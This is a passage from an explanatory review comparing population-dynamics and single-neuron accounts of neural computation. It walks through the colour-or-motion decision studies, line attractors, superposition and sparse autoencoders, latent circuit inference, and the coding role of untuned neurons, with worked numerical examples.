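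The most ambitious version of the case holds that explanation should start with the activity of the population and turn to single cells afterwards. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (Lin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two traditions. The "Sherringtonian" tradition is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing signals from one nerve cell to the next. The "Hopfieldian" tradition is named after John Hopfield, a physicist who showed how a network could store memories as stable patterns of activity. A Sherringtonian explains a decision by identifying the neurons that add up the evidence and the cells they signal to. A Hopfieldian explains it by the path that activity takes through a space of possible states, and turns to cells and their wiring only to explain the shape of that space.

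Sherringtonians and Hopfieldians can agree on a lot of data. A Sherringtonian can accept the population vector, for instance, because each cell has a definite role in it. Grid cells, which fire whenever an animal reaches one of several places laid out in a regular lattice, seem to favour the Sherringtonian view. Hopfieldians answer that the lattice emerges from the way a whole population keeps track of position. That may well be true, but a cell can emerge from a population and still do a particular job within it. Hopfieldians need a case that a cell-by-cell account fails to explain, and the usual candidate is an experiment on monkeys that had to judge either colour or motion.

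### Colour or motion

Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a patch of moving red and green dots for three-quarters of a second. On some trials the monkey had to report whether the dots moved mostly left or right, and on others whether they were mostly red or green. The shape and colour of the fixation point indicated which question applied. The monkey answered after a delay by moving its eyes to one of two targets. The strength of the motion and colour varied independently from trial to trial, so the same dots could require opposite answers to the two questions.

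Both monkeys learned to base their choices mainly on the relevant property. The question was what happened to information about the irrelevant one. Many earlier studies of attention suggested that the brain filters out irrelevant information in sensory areas, so that little of it reaches the prefrontal cortex, where the decision forms.

The team recorded in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area involved in choosing eye movements. They collected 388 responses from single neurons and 1,014 from clusters of neurons they could not separate. A typical cell had mixed selectivity, meaning its firing depended on the coming choice, the motion, the colour and which question applied. Some cells varied with only one of these, but they lay at the edges of a continuum that included nearly every combination and did not form a distinct group.

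So the team gave up on interpreting cells one by one. They averaged each unit's firing over trials of the same kind and treated the averages at each moment as one point in state space. Successive points form a trajectory. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the points varied most, and kept the first twelve to reduce noise. They also estimated how strongly each unit's firing depended on choice, motion, colour and context. The estimates for one variable across all units define a direction in state space. The team made the four directions perpendicular to one another and used them as axes.

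The trajectories were much simpler than the responses of individual cells. While the dots were on the screen, activity moved steadily along the choice axis, towards opposite ends for the two targets. This movement apparently reflected the monkey's accumulating evidence, and the activity held its position on the axis after the dots disappeared. Motion pushed the activity sideways along the motion axis, and stronger motion pushed it further. Colour did the same along its own axis. Both shifts had faded by the time the dots went off. The axes pointed the same way whichever question applied, but the trajectories for the two questions lay in different parts of the state space.

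The irrelevant property also caused a sideways excursion. In monkey A, strong motion (about 50 percent of the dots moving together) displaced activity further when it was irrelevant than moderate motion (about 15 percent) did when it was relevant. Yet the irrelevant motion barely affected the monkey's choices, while the relevant motion had a large effect. Mante and colleagues found that inputs were somewhat weaker when irrelevant, but judged the reduction far too small to explain the behaviour.

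They also ruled out two other explanations. The brain might turn the motion axis towards the choice axis when motion matters, so that motion pushes directly towards a choice, or it might turn the choice axis instead. Neither axis turned nearly enough to explain the result. The same input somehow moved activity along the same choice axis in one context but not in the other.

The result was less clear in monkey F. Its motion signals behaved like monkey A's, but units that responded to colour evidence for one choice tended to respond the same way to the choice itself, so the team could not rule out early filtering of colour. The analysis sets the axes of the plots at right angles, so evidence that two variables are separate has to come from the underlying pattern across units.

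The team recorded most units in different sessions, so every trajectory is a rearrangement of averages from units recorded one or a few at a time. The trajectories reveal an order that is very hard to see in separate tuning curves, which is a good argument for analysing populations. The recordings alone don't show that the population computes, and the paper relies on a model for that claim.

### A line attractor and a selection vector

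Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network on a version of the task. In a recurrent network, the units send signals back to one another, so activity at each moment depends on activity a moment earlier. This network received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and a context signal, and had to produce a positive or negative output. The team specified the task, and training determined how the network performed it. After training, the irrelevant input had no effect on the network's choices, and the network's activity followed trajectories much like those in the monkeys.

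To find out how it worked, they used fixed-point analysis, a method that David Sussillo had developed with Omri Barak. The rule that drives a recurrent network can be written

dx/dt = F(x, u)

where x is the state of all the units and u is the input. With the input held constant, a fixed point is a state at which F is zero, so that activity stays where it is. A computer can search for such points by starting from many states that the network visits and adjusting each one until F is as small as possible. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly. The researcher can then calculate what happens to a small push in any direction: whether it grows, dies away or persists.

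In each context, the analysis found a row of closely spaced, nearly stable points running from one choice to the other, called an approximate line attractor. Activity pushed off the line returns to it, but can rest almost anywhere along it. The network stores the evidence so far as the position of its activity on the line.

After a push, however, activity may return to the line further along from where it started. The selection vector is used to calculate the size of this shift. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, write the shift as s · i, where s is the selection vector and i is the push a brief input gives the network. The dot is the same weighted sum used to read activity along a direction.

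A toy network with three quantities shows how this can solve the monkeys' problem. Let c be the position along the choice axis, p the motion signal and q the colour signal:

dc/dt = k₁p + k₂q
dp/dt = −p
dq/dt = −q

If p and q are zero, the state does not change, whatever the value of c. These states form the line attractor. A brief pulse of motion sets p to 1. As p decays exponentially back to zero, it moves c by a total of k₁. Let k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0 in the motion context, and k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1 in the colour context. The pulse then moves c by 1 when motion is relevant and by 0 when it is not, although p changes in the same way in both contexts. The selection vector is (1, k₁, k₂) and the pulse is (0, 1, 0), so their dot product is k₁, which is 1 in the motion context and 0 in the colour context.

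In the trained network, the context signal moves the whole state to a different region, where the units respond more or less steeply to further input. This changes how activity flows back to the line, without anyone setting k₁ and k₂ by hand. The shift in state would explain why the monkeys' trajectories for the two questions lay in different places.

Mante and colleagues stress that the line attractor and the selection vector exist only at the population level. No single unit in the network is the selection vector, and a list of tuning curves would not reveal it. A full list of the connections would be enough to predict everything the network does, since the simulation runs on nothing else, but it would not show why the irrelevant input fails to affect the choice. This is a good case for the Hopfieldian order of explanation, at least for the model. The team did not measure a selection vector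 in the monkeys, so extending the explanation to the brain depends on how similar the model's trajectories are to those recorded in the monkeys.

### Similar trajectories, different mechanisms

Networks that work differently can produce similar trajectories. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to prefrontal responses from monkeys and found two that performed equally well. In one, the connections within the prefrontal cortex had different effects in the two contexts, much as in the trained network. In the other, those effects stayed the same and context subtly changed the inputs. The second model uses a form of the early selection that the 2013 paper had seemed to rule out.

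Pagan and colleagues, who include Mante and Sussillo, worked out the possible mechanisms. An input must shift activity along the line more when it is relevant than when it is irrelevant, so s · i must differ between contexts. Either s or i can change, and a change in i can lie along the choice axis or at right angles to it. That gives three basic mechanisms, and any network that fits their assumptions uses one of them or a mixture. The table shows an invented case of each. In each list, the first number refers to the choice axis, and the third stands for a part of the input that never affects the choice.

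| Mechanism | Input, relevant / irrelevant | Selection vector, relevant / irrelevant | Shift, relevant / irrelevant | Effect of context on the choice axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector changes | (0, 1, 5) / (0, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 0, 0) | 1 / 0 | Builds up gradually |
| Input changes, at right angles to the choice axis | (0, 1, 5) / (0, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 1, 0) | 1 / 0 | Builds up gradually |
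| Input changes, along the choice axis | (1, 0, 5) / (0, 0, 5) | (1, 1, 0) / (1, 1, 0) | 1 / 0 | Immediate |

In the second and third rows, the total size of the input is 5.1 when it is relevant and 5.0 when it is not. This difference of 0.1 accounts for all of the behaviour, but someone comparing the two sizes would probably conclude that context does not change the input. So although the large irrelevant signals in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex rule out an input that disappears when it is irrelevant, they do not rule out one that changes slightly in the direction that affects behaviour.

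To find out which mechanism animals use, Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a similar task with sounds. A rat heard a 1.3-second train of clicks, each from the left or right and either high or low in pitch. In one context it had to turn towards the side with more clicks, and in the other, right if most clicks were high and left if most were low. The clicks came at random but precisely known times, so the team could measure the effect of a single click, which is difficult with a continuous patch of dots.

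They recorded 3,495 neurons from two frontal areas in seven rats. One area, the frontal orienting fields, may be the rat's counterpart of the monkey's frontal eye field. Silencing it on both sides of the brain made three rats less accurate. The average trajectories looked much like the monkeys'. Irrelevant clicks still caused excursions, and the choice axes for the two contexts were on average only 1.6 degrees apart.

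All the rats performed the task well, but they differed considerably in how long context took to change the effect of a click. This timing should also affect behaviour, because a click that takes effect slowly has less time to influence the choice if it comes near the end. The theory predicted a specific link between a rat's neural activity and the way it weighed the clicks, and the data confirmed it.

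In the same study, Pagan and colleagues built artificial networks across the whole range of mechanisms compatible with the existing data. Networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting connections step by step to reduce errors, ended up in only one corner of that range. A trained network's solution is therefore poor evidence that an animal uses the same one, even when the trajectories match.

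A supporter of the population doctrine can reply that all three mechanisms are described in terms of populations. The choice axis, the input and the selection vector are all directions in state space, and the theory that uses them yielded a correct prediction about individual animals. On this reading, the disagreement is about which population mechanism is at work, and there is no rival single-neuron account of the same data. That is a fair reply, but the mechanisms also differ in where context has its effect. A change in the selection vector must happen within the decision-making area, while a change in the input may originate in a sensory area several connections away. Determining which one occurs requires answering a question about pathways, of the kind Sherrington asked. Researchers who look for small "latent circuits" inside such networks are also trying to bring wiring back into the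 explanation.

The line attractor may describe only part of a decision. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that prefrontal activity first moves in a straight line as evidence accumulates and then begins to rotate. Pagan and colleagues saw a similar turn in rats and limited their theory to the straight part.

*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) reports a related change on single trials, using simultaneous recordings of hundreds of neurons in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats. At first, sensory input mostly drove the activity. The activity then turned in a new direction, nearly at right angles to the old one, and was driven largely by the brain's internal dynamics. The researchers suggested that the rat commits to a choice at this turn. Consistent with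 this, clicks heard before the turn affected the choice and clicks heard after it did not, even though the timing of the turn varied widely between trials. Their simplified model of the turn also reproduced both the gradual climb in firing seen in some cells during a decision and the jump seen in others. The click result supports the doctrine more strongly than average trajectories can, because a change measured across the population on a single trial indicated which evidence the animal would use. It is still a correlation, and showing that the turn causes the commitment would require triggering or preventing the turn.

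## The case for separable parts inside the population

Some researchers accept that single neurons are often the wrong parts, but still expect a population's activity to break down into parts that they can list, name and test separately. For example, no sensible label fits the InceptionV1 unit that responds to both cats and cars, but "cat face" and "car front" are good labels, so each may be a real part of the network that shares the unit with others. These researchers disagree about what the parts are. Depending on the method, a part may be a direction in state space, a node in a small hidden circuit, a group of neurons, or one component of a single neuron's response.

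### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether an artificial network can represent more features than it has units. They built very small networks that compress a list of features into a shorter list of numbers and then try to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present, h is the compressed state, and x′ is the network's reconstruction of x. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the state space of h. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

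If h has only two numbers, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other. Suppose three features instead have directions 120 degrees apart, each of length 1, and b is zero. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so the reading for each feature is its own strength minus half the strength of each of the other two.

| Features present | Compressed state h | Readings before the ReLU | Recovered values |
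|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the first feature is present, the other two get false readings of −0.5. The ReLU sets these to zero, so the recovery is perfect. When two features are present, each halves the other's reading, so the recovered values are wrong. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the state is the same as when none are present, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

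In this example, the first of the two hidden units has an activation of 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the others, while the second unit responds to two of the features, with opposite signs. A researcher who studied the units one at a time would find mixed responses, even though the three features are orderly.

Whether the overlap is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others and always at strength 1, and all three matter equally. The squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

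3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The network could instead give two features an axis each and always guess p for the third, which has an average error of p − p². If each feature is present 1 percent of the time, the error is 0.00015 with overlap and 0.0099 without it, about 65 times larger. If each is present half the time, overlap is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25. The errors are equal at p = 1/3. Overlap works better for rare features because it causes errors only when features occur together, which rare features seldom do, while ignoring the third feature causes an error whenever it appears. Elhage and colleagues think that many real features are rare. For instance, most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

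Their trained networks behaved accordingly. With five features of different importance and two hidden units, a network whose features were always present learned the two most important ones, at right angles, and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it arranged all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each produces a false reading of about +0.31 for the other. A ReLU alone does not remove this reading, but the network can cancel it with a negative constant in b. A network without the ReLU never gained from representing extra features, because it could not remove false readings of either sign.

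The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units, so a layer with thousands of units could in principle represent far more features than it has units. But the toy networks built by Elhage and colleagues show only that superposition can happen. The researchers chose the features themselves and made them independent, and they say it is very unclear how much carries over to real networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studied toy models with 1,000 features and found that more frequent features were better represented and that most features were either almost fully represented or not represented at all. Changing the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also changed how much superposition occurred, so the amount of overlap in a network depends partly on training.

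### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

In a real network, the researcher can read h but knows neither the features nor their directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to work backwards from h. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Record a layer's activation vector h for a very large number of inputs.
2. Turn each h into a code f = ReLU(Eh + c), which usually has many more entries than the layer has units.
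3. Rebuild the activation vector from the code as ĥ = Df + d.
4. Adjust E, c, D and d to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ over all the recorded vectors.
5. For each entry of the code, look at the inputs that make it largest and give it a label.

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total activity of the code, so that only a few entries are active for any one input. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D must have a fixed length, or training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns.

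These columns are called the dictionary. Each is a direction in the layer's state space, and researchers usually take it to be the direction of one feature, with the matching entry of f as that feature's strength. This assumes that the network's features are rarely active and add up linearly. It also assumes that the sparsest accurate description of the activity is the one the network uses, though the loss rewards only sparseness and accuracy.

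The three-feature example shows how this assumption can fail. A dictionary with the three original directions can rebuild the state (0.5, 0.87) exactly by adding the first and second features, each at strength 1. This decomposition is correct, and better than the network's own recovery. But if the dictionary has a fourth direction halfway between the first two, that direction alone can rebuild the same state, and the sparseness penalty falls from 2λ to λ. If the two features often occur together, a larger dictionary is likely to include an entry for the pair. Elhage and colleagues regard "cat" and "car" as features and "cat plus car" as only a mixture, but the loss has no term that distinguishes features from mixtures.

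Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature and preferred one that might settle such cases, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to a given dictionary without training the larger network. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that sparse autoencoders have become a popular way to interpret language models, but that a person usually has to label the results, and asks whether those results are the true components. Answering this requires intervening on the directions and comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of finding them.

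### A small circuit inside a large network

A sparse autoencoder usually splits a network's activity into more parts than the network has units. Neuroscientists who record from the cortex more often look for far fewer parts than neurons, and ask how those parts affect one another. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, studied the same colour-or-motion task as Mante and colleagues. The line attractor and selection vector had described how activity moved in that task, but not which connections made it move that way. Langdon and Engel tried to recover a small wiring diagram from the activity alone.

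Their method treats the varied responses of many neurons as mixtures of a few interacting nodes:

y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + ReLU(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

Here y is the neurons' activity, x is the nodes' activity, u is the task input, and z is the choice. The matrix w_rec contains the connections between nodes, and Q determines how much each node contributes to each neuron. A computer adjusts Q and the three sets of connections until Qx matches the recorded activity and the circuit also produces the right choices.

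Suppose one neuron's activity is 0.6 times the motion node plus 0.8 times the choice node, and another's is 0.8 times the motion node minus 0.6 times the choice node. Both neurons have mixed selectivity. But adding 0.6 times the first neuron's activity to 0.8 times the second's gives exactly the motion node's activity. Because the columns of Q are at right angles, a similar sum recovers every node.

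Langdon and Engel first tried the method on an artificial recurrent network of 50 units that they had trained on the task. A circuit of eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice, accounted for 96 percent of the variance in the network's activity. In this circuit, the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. They had inferred the circuit without using the network's own connections. When they translated those connections into the coordinates of the nodes, the result correlated at 0.89 with the inferred circuit.

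They also tested whether weakening the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes would make colour interfere with judgements of motion, as the diagram implies it should. They translated this weakening into small changes across the whole network's connections, and colour did begin to interfere. This is close to ablating one part, although that part is neither a unit nor a single connection.

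The same networks also had a selection vector, which Langdon and Engel consider a local, linear description of the inhibition. If they are right, the Hopfieldian account and the wiring diagram describe the same mechanism, and the diagram also shows which connections to change to disrupt it.

The monkey data are harder to interpret. Langdon and Engel fitted the circuit to the prefrontal recordings from the 2013 study, 727 from monkey A and 574 from monkey F. In both animals they found the irrelevant property clearly suppressed, whereas Mante and colleagues had found only a small reduction. When they set the connections between nodes to zero and refitted the model, much of the suppression disappeared and the earlier result returned. So the same recordings contain some directions along which irrelevant signals are strong and others along which they are weak.

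Langdon and Engel have two reasons to prefer the directions with suppression. First, if the brain relies on suppression, it should be weaker when the monkey makes a mistake. It was weaker in both monkeys on trials where colour and motion indicated opposite answers. The second reason comes from the artificial network, where a linear decoder found a strong signal about irrelevant motion. Pushing activity along the circuit's motion direction shifted the network's choices, but an equal push along the decoder's direction hardly affected them, so the decoder had found information that the network did not use. Nobody has made the equivalent pushes in the monkeys, so the case for the brain depends on the error trials, which provide only correlational evidence.

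All 200 networks that Langdon and Engel trained on the task used some form of this suppression. But Pagan and colleagues had shown that networks trained by gradient descent develop only a small part of the range of possible mechanisms, which makes the agreement among the 200 networks weaker support.

### Groups of neurons with different jobs

In the latent circuit, any neuron can belong partly to every node. Dubreuil, Valente and their co-workers (2022) asked when a network needs distinct types of neurons, each with its own pattern of connections. As Márton, Zhou and Rajan explain in *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, Dubreuil's team trained artificial networks on five tasks common in neuroscience, then fitted a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the trained weights and drew new weights from it at random. The new network keeps the overall statistics of the old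 one but loses any division into groups.

In a hypothetical network, half the neurons have weights (2, 0) for motion and colour, and the other half have (0, 2). A single bell-shaped distribution fitted to all of them is centred on (1, 1), so many of the new neurons drawn from it respond about equally to both, which no neuron in the original network did. If the task depended on the two groups, performance should fall.

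Performance fell on only two of the five tasks, a context-dependent decision like the colour-or-motion task and a judgement of whether a second stimulus matched an earlier one. A fully mixed population was enough for the other three, including a simple perceptual decision.

The toy network for the colour-or-motion task shows why separate groups of neurons matter when a task depends on context. Context had to lower k₁, the effect of motion on the choice, without lowering k₂, the effect of colour, or the reverse. A context signal that makes neurons less responsive lowers both k₁ and k₂ if all the neurons are of one type. But if one group passes on motion and another passes on colour, context can quieten either group without affecting the other.

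Márton and colleagues conclude that the choice between single-neuron profiles and population dynamics was a false one. Their evidence supports a slightly narrower claim, that some tasks require groups in networks of this kind. It does not settle whether cortical neurons form such groups, and findings from rodent studies differ. The result is also a reason not to generalize from one task, because an experimenter who trained animals only on simple perceptual decisions might never see groups that another task would reveal.

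### Overlapping responses in one neuron

A single neuron's response can also be a sum of parts. Midbrain dopamine neurons respond to a reward in two overlapping phases. Researchers have suggested that the early phase signals salience (that something noteworthy has happened) and the later phase signals the reward's value. Counting all the spikes after the reward combines the two signals.

Tolooshams, Matias and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable deep learning for deconvolutional analysis of neural signals*, developed a method called DUNL to separate them. Ba, one of its developers, describes it as a type of sparse autoencoder. Its dictionary consists of short response shapes called kernels, and its code gives the time and strength of each occurrence. The expected activity at time t is

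μ(t) = a + Σₖ Σᵢ xₖᵢ hₖ(t − tᵢ)

where a is the baseline, hₖ is a kernel, and xₖᵢ is the strength with which event i, at time tᵢ, triggers it. Training finds the kernels and strengths that make the recorded spikes most probable, with a penalty that keeps the code sparse. The encoder does not have separate weights of its own, as in the sparse autoencoder above. It uses the same kernels as the decoder and improves its estimate of the code over repeated steps, 100 of them in *Perception and neural representation of intermittent odor stimuli in mice*.

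Suppose a salience kernel adds 3, 1 and 0 spikes in three successive moments and a value kernel adds 0, 2 and 2. A small reward that triggers both at strength 1 produces 3, 3 and 2 spikes, or 8 in all. A larger reward that triggers the salience kernel at strength 1 and the value kernel at strength 3 produces 3, 7 and 6 spikes, or 16 in all. The total spike count doubles although the value signal triples.

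In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Tolooshams and colleagues applied DUNL to 40 dopamine neurons in mice that received rewards of 0.1 to 20 microlitres, sometimes after an odour that announced a reward but not its size. They gave DUNL the times of the odours and rewards, but not the amounts, and had it learn one odour kernel and two reward kernels. The strength of one reward kernel hardly changed with reward size, while the strength of the other rose steeply and tracked reward size better than the spike count over the 600 milliseconds after the reward did. The advantage was clear for unannounced rewards and borderline for announced ones (p = 0.05). Leaving roughly the first 125 to 150 milliseconds out of the spike count makes it track reward size better, but DUNL still did better than the best such window.

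Tolooshams and colleagues did not specify salience and value in advance, so DUNL's result is good evidence that the response has two components, although they did set the number of components to two. They note that this number can be chosen by testing the fit on held-out data. When they repeated the analysis on calcium signals from 56 dopamine neurons, they used three reward kernels, because the indicator brightens faster than it fades, so increases and decreases in firing produce signals with different shapes. They argue that with only two kernels, both would have mixed salience and value. Even with three, DUNL tracked reward size better than a simple average of the signal only when they combined all three kernels.

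Ba writes that neurons typically encode several concepts "in superposition", but uses the word more loosely than Elhage and colleagues, who mean that a network represents more features than it has units. Here, 40 neurons share only three kernels, and the responses overlap in time within each cell. Nothing in the result suggests that the brain is short of neurons.

### What would count against separable parts

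The most direct evidence against this position would be parts that change whenever the method changes. Langdon and Engel ran an easier test of whether the parts stay the same. They fitted 100 circuits to each artificial network from random starting points, and the connections of the ten best correlated at 0.98 on average. They also fitted circuits after scrambling the match between neural responses and trial types. These circuits could still perform the task, but their connections varied more, so the real fits reflect the recordings and not just the task.

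Agreement between repeated fits shows only that a method reaches one answer under its own assumptions, and those assumptions differ sharply between methods. Latent circuit inference requires a few directions at right angles, while a sparse autoencoder allows a great many that overlap, so the two are very unlikely to return the same list of parts from the same data. Even within latent circuit inference, removing the connections between the model's nodes changed what the monkeys' prefrontal cortex seemed to do with irrelevant signals. A defender of separable parts can answer that a worse method will find worse parts, and that interventions can show which method is worse. Interventions did show this in the artificial network, where Langdon and Engel could push activity in any direction. Without such an intervention in an animal, a preference for one list over another depends largely on which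 assumptions seem plausible.

The other threat is structure that no reasonable list captures. Elhage and colleagues require that a feature's meaning not depend on the values of the others. Suppose activity along one direction means "go left" when a second direction is active and "go right" when it is not. A researcher could list the two cases as separate parts, but if the meaning depended on ten other directions in this way, that one direction would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, cases. Variables that lie on a curve, such as a compass heading, cause a similar problem, because a list of directions can divide the circle into any number of parts, such as 8 or 80.

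A list of parts may also be incomplete. In monkeys A and F, the eight directions of the latent circuit accounted for only 11 and 7 percent of the total variance in the prefrontal responses. The rest may be noise or activity unrelated to the task. It may also include parts that Langdon and Engel did not look for, since they had tied every node to an input or a choice in advance.

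## Whether neurons without selectivity carry information that the brain uses

A method that ties every part of a population to an input or a choice tends to miss cells whose average firing has no visible relation to either. Such cells are common, and for decades most researchers left them out of their analyses. Some now argue that a decoder does better with these cells than without them, which researchers can test using recordings. A better decoder would not show that the animal also does better with these cells, which is much harder to test.

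### Subtracting shared noise

In the earlier example of two neurons and four trials, subtracting a flat neuron's count from a selective neuron's count sorted the trials perfectly, but the two neurons had a noise correlation of 1. To see what happens at lower correlations, suppose that the counts on one trial are

r₁ = f(s) + n₁

r₂ = c + n₂

Here s is the stimulus, f(s) is the selective neuron's average response to it, and c is the flat neuron's average response, which is the same for every stimulus. The two neurons' noise terms on that trial are n₁ and n₂. Both have variance V, and their correlation is ρ.

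The flat neuron's count alone gives no clue to s, but it does give a clue to n₁. If the flat neuron fires 10 spikes more than usual and ρ is 0.5, the best linear guess is that the selective neuron's count is 5 too high. A decoder can subtract that guess:

r₁ − ρ(r₂ − c) = f(s) + (n₁ − ρn₂)

The remaining noise has variance V − 2ρ²V + ρ²V = V(1 − ρ²). The signal f(s) survives intact, because the flat neuron contains none of it to subtract. Linear Fisher information is the squared slope of f divided by the noise variance, so it rises by the factor given earlier, 1/(1 − ρ²). If ρ is negative, the decoder adds a share of the flat neuron's excess and gains just as much. (Ordinary artificial networks have no such noise, so the argument does not carry over to them directly.)

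| Noise correlation ρ | Noise variance left with weight ρ | Gain in information | Noise variance left with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | 180% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 4% | 160% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 36% | 178% | 40% |

The last column is for a decoder that subtracts the flat neuron's whole excess instead of the fraction ρ. At a correlation of 0.2, this decoder is noisier than one that ignores the flat neuron, and subtraction helps only if the weight is below 0.4. A circuit in the brain would therefore need synapses of roughly the right strength to benefit from the flat neuron.

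Average noise correlations in real recordings are at most about 0.2, so a single flat neuron adds barely any information to a single selective one. A large group of flat neurons can add much more to a large selective group, because averaging over a group leaves mostly the noise that its cells share. Suppose there are 100 selective neurons with identical tuning curves and 100 flat ones, each with noise variance V, and any two neurons have a noise correlation of 0.1. The average of the selective group then has a noise variance of 0.109V, of which 0.1V is shared. The flat group's average has the same noise variance, and the noise in the two averages has a correlation of 0.1/0.109, or 0.92. Subtracting the flat average from the selective one increases the information slightly more than sixfold. Adding another 100 selective neurons with the same tuning instead would increase it by only 4 percent.

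The sixfold benefit is close to the best case for flat neurons. If half of the selective neurons fired more as the stimulus increased and the other half fired less, a decoder could cancel the shared noise by subtracting one half's activity from the other's, and the flat neurons would add nothing. Most brain areas contain selective neurons with many different preferences, so the real benefit is probably much smaller.

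### How flat does a flat cell have to be?

In the 2017 preprint *Untuned but not irrelevant*, Zylberberg concluded that untuned neurons can improve a population's code without any hidden tuning, and that under some conditions replacing tuned neurons with untuned ones makes the code more informative. The first result addresses the objection that apparently untuned cells in a recording are weakly tuned cells that failed a significance test.

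A pair of neurons is enough to illustrate both conclusions. Let the second neuron's average response change k times as steeply with the stimulus as the first's. The information in the pair, relative to the first neuron alone, is

1 + (k − ρ)² / (1 − ρ²)

A flat partner has k = 0 and a partner with the same tuning has k = 1. At ρ = 0.8, the flat partner raises the information 2.8-fold, while the similar partner raises it by only 11 percent. At ρ = 0.2, the flat partner adds 4 percent and the similar one adds 67 percent. The flat partner adds more only when ρ exceeds 0.5. A partner with k = ρ adds nothing, because a decoder that used it to remove noise would lose as much from the weaker signal as it gained from the lower noise.

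*Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024) derives a related rule for pairs of neurons. Positive noise correlation increases the information they carry only if it exceeds a threshold, which depends on how similar their tuning curves are. If the slope of one tuning curve is half that of the other, the threshold is 0.8, well above typical correlations. If one slope is zero, the threshold is zero, so even a weak correlation helps.

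The "flat" neuron might have a small slope that the experimenter missed, say one-tenth as steep as its partner's. Without noise correlation, it would add 1 percent to the information. At ρ = 0.5, it would add 21 percent if it slopes the same way as its partner and 48 percent if it slopes the opposite way, compared with 33 percent for a truly flat neuron. Hidden tuning can therefore raise or lower the benefit, but when noise is correlated, a neuron can add information without any tuning.

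In a calculation, Zylberberg can set a slope to exactly zero. He also analysed recordings from mouse visual cortex, which Allen Institute's *Untuned but not irrelevant* (2018) identifies as Allen Brain Observatory data. A recorded cell is called untuned if the experimenter could not detect any dependence of its firing on the stimulus, and detecting one takes enough trials and suitable stimuli. In one kind of memory task, tests with eight locations found persistent firing in about 30 percent of cells in part of the monkey prefrontal cortex, while tests with a denser grid of 16 locations found it in as many as 70 percent. A cell can also be tuned to a combination of variables but to none of them individually. For example, a cell that fires for red dots moving left and green dots moving right shows no average preference for a colour or a direction, although it is nonlinearly mixed.

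Researchers can partly address this by removing the noise correlations from the data. They shuffle each neuron's trials separately among repeats of the same condition, which preserves its tuning curve but leaves its noise uncorrelated with its neighbours'. A cell that helps through weak tuning will still help after the shuffle, but one that helps only by cancelling noise will not.

### Recordings from monkeys and people

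Leavitt, Pieper and colleagues (2017), in *Correlated variability modifies working memory fidelity in primate prefrontal neuronal ensembles*, looked for such cells in monkeys doing a spatial memory task. They recorded groups of neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex with electrode arrays, so they could measure noise correlations as well as tuning curves. Their group had described a similar task in a conference abstract, *Spike count correlations in visual, visuomotor, and motor neurons of macaque prefrontal area 8A* (2012). Two macaques looked at a central spot, a striped patch appeared for half a second at one of 16 places, and the monkeys had to remember where it had been.

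In the 2017 study, cells that preferred similar locations appeared to be more strongly coupled, and cells with different preferences appeared to inhibit one another more. These correlations could improve or worsen a linear decoder's performance, depending on which cells it used. When the researchers searched for small groups of cells that decoded the location well, the groups often included cells that were "poorly WM-selective" (WM stands for working memory). Leavitt and colleagues concluded that these cells helped decoding by changing the group's correlation structure.

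Neurons labelled poorly selective may still be weakly tuned. A search through many groups of cells can also pick out cells that help only by luck, unless the researcher tests the winning group on fresh trials. Backen, Treue and Martinez-Trujillo (2018), in *Encoding of Spatial Attention by Primate Prefrontal Cortex Neuronal Ensembles*, found a similar advantage for choosing cells jointly. Their two macaques attended to one of two patches of moving dots. A group chosen for its combined performance needed fewer cells than a group of the best individual cells. Noise cancelling would produce this result, but so would choosing selective cells that carry less redundant information.

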